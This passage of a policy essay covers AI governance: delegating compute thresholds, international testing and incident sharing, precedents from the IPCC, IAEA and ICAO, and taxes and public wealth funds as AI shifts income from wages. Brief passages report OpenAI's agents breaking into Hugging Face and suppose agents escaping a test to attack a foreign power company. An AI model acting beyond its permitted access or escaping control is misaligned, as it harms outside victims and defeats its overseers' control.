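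The cap also shows why definitions need outside scrutiny. To enforce it, officials would have to determine what share of a company's research was done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. It helps that a developer has published such measures, but if the state adopted them without consulting anyone else, a regulated company would have decided how its own compliance is measured.

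Agencies can act faster by issuing a rule before consulting the public, and in the United States they often do so when they have good cause. In a sample of major rules issued without a prior proposal, the Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had asked for comments on 77 but never responded to the comments on 26 of them. A rule issued this way should therefore lapse unless the agency responds to the comments by a fixed date.

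Companies also need legal certainty, because they may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run that lasts for months before they have a model to which the rules apply. Transition periods largely address this concern. The EU gave providers of models already on sale in August 2025 two more years to comply. A regulator that lowers a threshold could similarly exempt models whose training began before the change, unless they turn out to be dangerous.

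Lawmakers can also limit what they delegate. California's legislators had a reasonable argument for refusing to let the Attorney General redefine who is covered, because that is a political choice for which voters can hold legislators responsible. But they could let an agency adjust the compute threshold within a range, say between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, after 60 days of public comment. Each change would expire after 18 months unless the legislature confirmed it. Developers would know how far the threshold could move, and the state would not have to wait until 2028 to cover models already in use.

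## What needs several governments acting together?

A government has no authority over a laboratory in another country, so governments need each other's help to check what developers do abroad, test models in comparable ways, warn of incidents that cross borders, and avoid competing to have the weakest rules. Willing countries could start comparable testing and incident warnings now, and an international scientific report already exists. But they could not inspect most of the leading laboratories, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The US government opposes new international bodies for AI. China supports global governance in principle but wants it to run through the United Nations.

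### What one government cannot do alone

Government officials have no right to enter an AI developer's offices in another country, whether they are British officials at OpenAI in San Francisco or American officials at DeepSeek in Hangzhou. A government that limits dangerous research at home therefore has to trust that foreign developers are not doing the same research in secret. Trust is a weak basis for accepting the drawbacks of such a limit, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

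Test results from different countries are hard to compare unless the testers agree on a method. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A British team that allows ten attempts will see it succeed at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), while a Japanese team that allows one attempt will see it succeed 20% of the time. Both results are correct, but a minister comparing them might think they came from different models.

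Governments can also learn about foreign accidents too late. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the reactor exploded, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only later that day. An AI incident can cross a border faster, since OpenAI's agents needed only an internet connection to reach Hugging Face. But governments including the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the explosion.

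Countries may weaken their rules for fear that developers will move somewhere cheaper, but if they all do so, none gains an advantage. The political scientist David Vogel described an opposite effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers met California's strict exhaust standards to keep selling there, and other places then adopted similar standards. Both effects could occur with AI. A developer that wants European customers must follow European rules wherever it is based, but it might avoid a rule on training or internal tests by doing that work elsewhere. International agreement is therefore most useful for the stages before a model goes on sale.

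### What already exists

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still accept its account of the evidence, but they are also free not to act on it.

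An annual report goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition reported that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two short updates came out between annual editions in autumn 2025, and more of these would help.

The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to make rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Dialogue's July meeting in Geneva, which brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society.

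The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects national testing institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 model to learn what makes results hard to compare. The network has no power over developers. Its members dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, probably to suit the Trump administration, though the new name also fits the work the network is best placed to do, which is measurement.

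### The proposals of 2026

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

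Such an institution would combine a standards body, an inspectorate and a crisis forum, but the leaders only asked states to explore it. They did not specify the thresholds, who would measure them or what states should do once they convened. The loose wording probably made it easier for governments as different as those of Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates to sign. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries had signed by 25 September, still without the United States or China.

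Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, made more detailed promises in Paris on 9 November. Nine companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The developers also promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

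The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint is fair, particularly about incidents, because the signatories set no deadline for reporting them and no penalty for failing to report. They agreed only on the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

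Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a Manchester Compact when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
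4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Governments could make the second and third mandatory, because an official can check whether a report arrived or an expert got access. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first, as the AI Security Institute's directors had just told Burnham. The first would be useful mainly if states agreed on what a developer must do when it cannot show that a model is under control. The fourth is too broad to check.

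The G20 works by consensus, so a single member could block the Compact. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. It describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which may be the most Britain can achieve in a year.

### A panel, an inspectorate or a standards body

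The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has volunteer scientists assess published studies instead of doing its own research. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but governments find it hard to dispute a sentence that their own delegates accepted. The first IPCC report came out in 1990, two years before governments signed the UN climate convention.

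The IPCC relies on a large open literature. Many researchers are also willing to assess the evidence on AI, but companies own much of the best evidence and can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. An AI panel would do better to let scientists decide the wording, as they do now, and ask governments to obtain confidential data for the panel.

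The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal secret nuclear work. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy to look for. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

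Nuclear inspections rely on materials that are rare, measurable and hard to make. AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips, which few companies can manufacture and which developers need in large numbers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking these chips and having them save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. But the same chips run ordinary services, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Finished models, unlike plutonium, can also be stolen by copying.

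The politics would be harder still, because an AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on the leading powers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their sites to open.

Nuclear inspection has also failed in countries that had accepted it. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, which warned other governments, and tested a bomb in 2006.

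The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Its council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and a country that does not comply must notify ICAO of how its practice differs. ICAO audits national regulators rather than airlines and cannot fine anyone. Countries enforce its standards by controlling access to their own airspace and airports. In May 2021, for example, American officials judged that Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023.

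AI developers want foreign customers much as airlines want foreign destinations, so the risk of losing access to foreign markets could also push them to meet international standards. A standards body for AI could set minimum requirements for isolating models during tests, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access. However, AI lacks aviation's well-established engineering measurements, and governments would find it harder to block a downloadable model than an aircraft.

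Such a body could start before every major power joins. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, 26 years after the conference that founded it. But the United States, then the dominant aircraft maker, hosted that conference, while an AI body might have to start without the country that leads the AI industry. ICAO is still the best of the three precedents to copy first, because members can enforce standards like ICAO's at home without entering laboratories in other countries.

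### The American and Chinese positions

The US government has consistently opposed global AI governance. It objected to the UN's Global Dialogue before it launched in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A year later, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

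G20 ministers, including China's, then agreed on the American-backed Carolina Principles. The principles favour existing rules for each sector, with new regulation only for novel issues, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, said at the Security Council on 23 September that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

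There is a reasonable case for this position, since a global regulator could be slow and rival governments could use it to obstruct American research or justify censorship. The case against sharing incident reports is much weaker, because sharing them gives foreign officials no authority over anyone. The United States has accepted a version of this with China, its main rival. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

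China's government presents itself as a supporter of shared rules. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told G20 ministers that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards and that openness is a way to narrow the gap between countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

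China gives up little by taking these positions. Its officials have called for common standards without offering to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Their support for open models helps poorer countries, but open models cannot be recalled once released. Some Chinese researchers and companies have gone further. Qiao and colleagues, who were not speaking for the Chinese government, recommend coordinated verification that would let others check and compare safety commitments over time.

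### What could start without either country

Comparable testing would be the easiest joint work to expand. Testing institutes can already examine the many Chinese models with published weights. They could agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed for each test, then divide the work. They would have more trouble with closed American models, because the White House could again ask companies to withhold them.

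Incident sharing could start with reports from the victims, including hospitals, companies and software projects. The governments that signed the Paris declaration could adopt one reporting form, a 24-hour contact point in each country, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting. The reports would show what agents had attacked and when, but investigators would usually need the developer's logs to find out why. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the declaration, so governments could fairly ask them for those logs.

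Setting common conditions for selling AI models would take more political courage. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia had a combined economy of about $33 trillion in 2024, somewhat larger than that of the United States. A developer might stop selling in Canada, but would be unlikely to leave all six markets. Retaliation by Washington is a greater danger than developers withdrawing, since President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The six could begin with a condition that several American companies have already accepted in principle, such as access for independent evaluators.

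Checking what happens inside American and Chinese AI laboratories would need the consent of both governments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council that countries should start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments could probably agree on that ban, but enforcing it would be harder. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. The new channel between Washington and Beijing is more modest but has a clearer use. If AI agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

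## How could governments tax income that moves from wages to AI?

Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so they could run short of money if AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI. They could respond by taxing spending and profits more heavily, or by taxing the technology itself. Economists mostly prefer taxes on spending and on unusually high profits, since a tax on machines discourages useful investment. The problem is not yet urgent. American workers' share of income is the lowest since at least 1947, but most of the fall came before modern AI, and a small increase in taxes on capital could replace the revenue lost if the share fell moderately further.

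### How automation lowers the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. Suppose a call centre earns $10 million a year after paying its suppliers, and $7 million of that goes to its staff, so its labour share is 70%. It then buys software to answer routine calls and cuts its staff. It wins more business and now earns $12 million a year, of which $6 million goes to staff. Its income has grown by a fifth, but its labour share has fallen to 50%.

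A lower labour share does not always mean lower pay. If the call centre had needed more people for difficult calls and paid its workers $7.5 million in total, they would have gained even though their share fell to 62.5%. Whether workers gain depends on how much new work the extra business creates for people.

### The American evidence in 2026

Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a labour share of 52.7% for the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figures differ because the bureau looks only at businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed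 people's earnings as pay.

Most of the decline since early 2000 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The bureau's measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000. Economists have blamed the decline on earlier automation, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies that need few workers.

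The fall has been faster lately. The share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, so it fell a full point in six months, and Crosby reports that corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter alone. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the data-centre boom distorts them. Gross income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips last only a few years, so buying more of them lowers the labour share even if no company's net profit rises.

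The evidence on jobs points more directly to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the research groups Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies reduced these white-collar jobs mostly by not hiring. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

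That contrast between industries is the best sign that AI is involved. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. White-collar employment also began to fall only five months after ChatGPT came out, when the chatbot could do little office work unaided. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" so far, with some signs that AI is replacing younger workers.

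If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. It rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had first put the increase at 2.1%. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. One quarter cannot establish a trend, but several such quarters in a row would be hard to explain without AI. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year after inflation. When pay grows more slowly than output per hour, labour's share of income can fall even while the economy grows.

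### What a shift would cost the treasury

Suppose a country's national income is $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, and is split evenly between wages and capital. The government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. Then 10% of national income, or $3 trillion, moves from wages to capital.

| $ trillion | Before | After the shift | After the shift, with 5.3% more income |
|---|---|---|---|
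| Wages | 15.0 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Capital income | 15.0 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Tax on wages (25%) | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| Tax on capital (15%) | 2.25 | 2.70 | 2.84 |
| Total tax | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The government loses $300 billion, or 5% of its revenue. Income would have to grow by about 5% to make up the loss, which would take a little over two years at 2.4% annual growth. Alternatively, the government could raise the tax rate on capital from 15% to 16.7%.

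This calculation understates the problem in some ways. Public salaries and pensions tend to grow with the economy, so a government that waits for growth would still have only 19% of national income to spend, down from 20%. It may also have to support people who lose their jobs. Growth that restores revenue would still leave workers far worse off, with $12.6 trillion in wages, down from $15 trillion. If wages disappeared completely, revenue would fall by a quarter, and national income would have to grow by a third to restore it.

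The US government also depends on wages more than the example suggests. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and only a fifth of the income tax revenue comes from business and investment income. Payroll taxes mainly fund Social Security pensions and Medicare, so those programmes could run short even while revenue from taxes on profits grew rapidly.

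Raising the rates on wages would work only up to a point. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula of Korinek and Lockwood's for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, wage taxes can raise at most 33% of GDP when workers receive half of all income, 29% when they receive 40%, and 9% when they receive 10%. Federal revenue is currently about 17% of GDP. Wage taxes could therefore still fund the federal government after a moderate shift of income away from wages, but not after an extreme one.

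### Two stages of automation

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that the right taxes depend on how far automation has gone. In their first stage, AI gradually displaces workers, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. They argue that governments should then shift taxes from labour to consumption and should not tax AI's capital (its chips, data centres and robots). Governments should also tax economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile, because taking part of a rent doesn't stop the project. Examples of rents include the value of unimproved land, rights to radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits.

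In the second stage, AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in more data centres and power plants. These companies pay hardly any wages, report little profit and produce few things for people to buy, so every familiar tax raises less. Governments might then have to tax the resources that the AI systems accumulate, including those that never appear as accounting profit. The best rate would depend on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Patient people would accept a low rate at first so that the AI systems could build more to tax later.

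Korinek and Lockwood offer the second stage as a hypothetical case for testing whether a tax system could cope. Governments would need to know when it had begun, because taxing AI capital is a mistake in the first stage but necessary in the second. The start would be hard to recognize because heavy investment with little profit is a sign of the second stage but also of any young industry in a boom. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the analysis, and the advice against taxing capital goods rests on economic theory much older than the company.

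### Taxing consumption

Most rich countries other than the United States have a value-added tax (VAT). A company charges the tax on what it sells and reclaims what its suppliers charged, so only the final customer bears the tax. A design firm would get back the VAT on its AI subscription, while someone paying for a chatbot at home would not. The tax therefore gives the firm no reason to avoid AI.

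Consumers pay a consumption tax through higher prices. They include shareholders spending their AI profits, but also retired people who already paid income tax on their savings. Poorer households pay a larger share of their income because they save little. At a rate of 10%, a household that earns and spends $40,000 pays about 10% of its income, while one that earns $1 million and spends $300,000 pays 3%.

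Korinek and Lockwood would solve this by taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. The richer household would then owe tax on $300,000 at a high rate. The tax office would have to track everyone's savings, and some people would disguise spending as investment, perhaps by buying a holiday home through a company.

A shareholder can postpone a consumption tax by reinvesting. The government loses little if the investments grow and the owner later spends the money in the same country, because it then taxes a larger sum. It could lose a lot if the owner moved abroad before spending it, or if a few people became so rich that they could never spend most of what they had.

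Consumption taxes also weaken the incentive to work, since an hour's pay buys less. Governments keep the rates fairly uniform partly to avoid weakening it further. Korinek and Lockwood think that as work becomes a smaller part of the economy, governments could set rates for practical reasons, for example by taxing digital services more heavily because they are easy to monitor.

### Taxing profits and wealth

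A corporate income tax collects more if AI raises companies' profits, and no one has to decide which profits came from AI. Shareholders pay most of the tax, though Congress's tax analysts assume that about a quarter falls on workers in the long run, because the tax leads companies to invest less, which slows wage growth.

For now, there may not be much AI profit to tax. The magazine Prospect points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make money while spending heavily on computers, and that the largest technology companies' profits come mainly from other products. Companies can also move profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of software to a subsidiary there. This works well for AI models because the subsidiary can license them to customers anywhere. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American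 multinationals from the tax's main rules.

Whether the tax discourages investment depends on its design. Suppose the rate is 20% and a profitable company can immediately deduct the whole cost of a $100 million data centre. Its tax bill falls by $20 million, so the government has in effect paid a fifth of the cost and will take a fifth of the income. If the data centre just earns back its cost, including interest, the government gains nothing overall and the tax gives the company no reason to cancel the project. If it earns $50 million more than that, the government gets $10 million. Korinek and Lockwood want a corporate tax that works roughly like this.

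Congress could also adopt a tax on excess profits without having to predict who will profit from AI. Speaking at Yale in November, Barr described two possible futures. In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity and the gains spread widely. In the other, a handful of winning companies and their investors keep the gains. The tax would raise little in the first case and a lot in the second.

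Many of the gains from AI reach shareholders as higher share prices. The United States taxes these gains only when the owner sells, and heirs usually pay no tax on what a share gained before they inherited it. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposes a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), while Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to pay a 50% levy in shares. A wealth tax would reach unsold shares, but officials would have to value private companies every year, and some owners would leave the country. Taxing the gains when the owner dies would require valuing the shares only once.

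### Should governments tax robots?

A robot tax is meant to treat machines and workers alike. If a company can pay a worker $100,000 to do a job or spend $104,000 on a machine that does it, the worker is cheaper before tax. But the employer's share of US payroll tax, 7.65%, raises the cost of the worker to $107,650, so the company buys the machine. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, and equipment and software at about 5%.

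A government could reduce this bias by cutting payroll taxes, but it would then need revenue from somewhere else. It could also refuse tax deductions for automation, or charge companies that automate and then lay people off. South Korea took a small step toward refusing deductions in 2017, when it announced a cut to a tax break for investment in automation. A charge on lay-offs would have missed most of the American white-collar shortfall, because employers left jobs unfilled instead of laying people off.

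The company that buys the robot pays the tax first. Its customers then pay through higher prices, and people who work alongside the machines may earn less. Companies could easily avoid the tax because "robot" has no clear definition. For example, an AI agent that replaces an accounts department runs on the same servers as the company's email. Companies could also avoid the tax by importing goods from automated factories abroad.

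Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the goods that companies use in production, even if it badly wants to help the poor. Taxing machines makes the country produce less from the same resources, and the government can redistribute income while losing less output by taxing what people earn and buy. This is the theory behind Korinek and Lockwood's advice.

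The proof assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for each kind of work and each product, and can tax away any pure profits. Real tax offices can see how much people earn, but they can't give someone a lower rate because a machine could do that person's job. Economists who dropped this assumption found a case for small robot taxes. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) concluded that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, have retired. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) used evidence on how industrial robots affected American wages to estimate the best tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value.

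A tax of this size would raise little revenue. It is meant to support the wages of people who compete with machines, and it reduces inequality only if those people earn less than average. The factory workers in the data broadly did, but the people who compete with AI may not. If AI mostly replaces programmers and analysts, a tax that protects their wages could widen inequality. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that more than 70% of declining employment will be in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs, but the forecast covers every kind of automation, not only AI. Until economists have better evidence on whose wages AI lowers, they cannot say whether the right tax is above zero.

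### Taxing tokens

AI models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers bill many of their customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on those bills. With a 10% tax, a provider that charged a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so Greece would get revenue when its residents used an American model. Small providers would be exempt. Providers would probably pass much of the tax on to customers, and the poorest users might give up the service.

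Providers can cheat by hiding the tokens that a model uses while reasoning, or by claiming that a cheaper model did the work. They can also often split the same text into tokens in more than one valid way, and report the lower count. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud company hosting the model should check the count. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea they take from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has made the first two methods work yet, so these audits would currently be the only option. The cloud company and the provider are also sometimes the same business, as at Google.

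A company can avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Free chatbots would also go untaxed, because there is no payment to take 10% of.

The larger problem is whom the tax should cover. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumers. A company that replaced its accounts staff with AI agents would owe nothing, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay. Exempting businesses is sensible for a sales tax, but it does not remove the incentive to replace workers, which is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing AI. The exemption also limits revenue. To recover the $300 billion lost in the example above, a 10% tax would need $3 trillion of consumer spending on AI, as much as all the income that had moved.

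Some politicians would go further. Roll Call reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants a tax on tokens, and that Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, wants one on commercial uses of AI. A tax on business use would raise more, but like a robot tax, it would discourage companies from using AI where it is better. It could also apply twice to the same work. A software company would pay the tax on the tokens it bought from OpenAI, and its business customers would pay it again on the product.

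### Taxing computing and electricity

A compute tax applies to the chips that run AI or to the operations they perform. Operations are easier to audit than tokens because they happen in large data centres. Korinek and Lockwood compare the idea to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Cloud companies would pass the tax on to customers, including scientists and hospitals, and could avoid it by building data centres abroad.

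Irwin and colleagues add that the number of operations is an unreliable measure of value. If a developer halves the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens, the compute tax also halves, even though the tokens replace the same amount of work. They count this as an advantage for token taxes. That would be true of a tax that charged a fixed amount per token, but under their own 10% charge, the tax would also halve if the provider passed the saving on to customers.

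Warren would tax the energy that data centres use. Data-centre companies would pay the tax at first, then pass it on to their users, including people who stream films. A tax that covered only electricity from the grid would encourage companies to build their own gas turbines, and any version would encourage them to build data centres in other countries. The tax would also raise far too little to replace wage taxes. American data centres use very roughly 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $2 billion. Raising $300 billion would take $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, many times what industrial customers now pay for the electricity itself.

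An energy tax makes more sense as a charge for pollution and for the power lines that data centres need, which other customers might otherwise pay for. One senator blocked a bill to protect households from those costs because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed his own tax on data centres and would also deny them some existing tax breaks, according to Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*. Ending the tax breaks is easier to defend, since people can agree that data centres should be taxed like other buildings whatever they think about AI.

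### Does AI need a special tax?

Existing taxes already apply to AI companies' profits, to their shareholders' dividends and, in many places, to their customers' purchases. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". He favours tax reforms that are worthwhile whatever happens with AI, especially those that would also help if it proved extremely disruptive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, though he has an obvious interest in reassuring people. Ramírez and colleagues think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces.

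Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota fears that taxing AI would slow it down and drive it abroad, particularly to China. This is a serious objection to taxes on computing and electricity, which a developer can escape by moving. It is much weaker against a consumption tax, because a company owes that tax where its customers are, even if the company moves.

Those who want to act early reply that new jobs can take a long time to arrive. Irwin and colleagues cite "Engel's Pause", from about 1790 to 1830, when output per British worker grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. Someone who started work in 1790 might have died before wages recovered. Even in the McKinsey forecast, about 11 million Americans move to new occupations, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also supports higher taxes. He wrote in January that the inequality he expects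 from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy", and warned billionaires that they would get a worse policy if they resisted.

Irwin and colleagues also argue that a government living off AI revenue may stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have, so it should pass a token tax while it still cares. But a token tax would also make the government depend on AI companies' sales. Norway has collected oil revenue for decades without neglecting its people, which suggests that strong institutions matter more than where the revenue comes from.

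Ordinary taxes are enough for a shift like the one in the example. Raising the tax on capital by 1.7 points would raise more revenue than any realistic tax on tokens or electricity, and it wouldn't require a definition of AI. The better argument for acting early is that large tax reforms are slow. Australia began collecting its consumption tax about a year after Parliament passed it in 1999, but its politicians had argued about the idea since the mid-1980s. Congress could debate the reform now and pass it in advance. For example, the tax rate on capital income could rise automatically whenever the labour share fell by a set amount, so the higher rate would never apply if AI never moved much income away from workers. The labour share would be averaged over several years to smooth out revisions.

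## Should the public own a share of AI companies?

If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, a government could respond by making everyone a shareholder. A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of a whole population and spends or hands out part of the return. Alaska and Norway have run such funds for decades, and companies find it harder to avoid a public shareholder than a tax on profits. But the payments would be modest. At today's share prices, a half stake in Anthropic would pay each American about $103 a year. A government that owned half of every AI company would lose money whenever it regulated them strictly, so small stakes in many kinds of company are safer than large stakes in a few.

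### How a public wealth fund works

A government can fill a fund with income from natural resources, taxes, budget surpluses or borrowed money. It then hires managers to invest the money and limits how much politicians can spend each year. How long the fund lasts depends on that limit. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation can pay out 4% indefinitely, but if it pays out 8% it loses half its real value in about 20 years.

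Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings, but they can't spend the principal unless voters approve another amendment. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 per Alaskan.

Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend. It was $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off energy payment), $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. A 2018 law lets the legislature withdraw about 5% of the fund's average recent value each year. That is now more than $5,000 per resident, so most of the money goes to public services rather than dividends.

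The principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund has been safer than the dividend. During a budget crisis in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that legislators have to approve the dividend annually like any other spending, even though a statute sets a formula for it.

Norway's fund is much larger. The state pays in its income from oil and gas, including a 78% tax on oil companies' profits and its earnings from fields it partly owns. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels put the fund's value at $1.8 trillion, or about $320,000 per Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund in an average year, which would be $54 billion, through the ordinary budget rather than as cheques to citizens.

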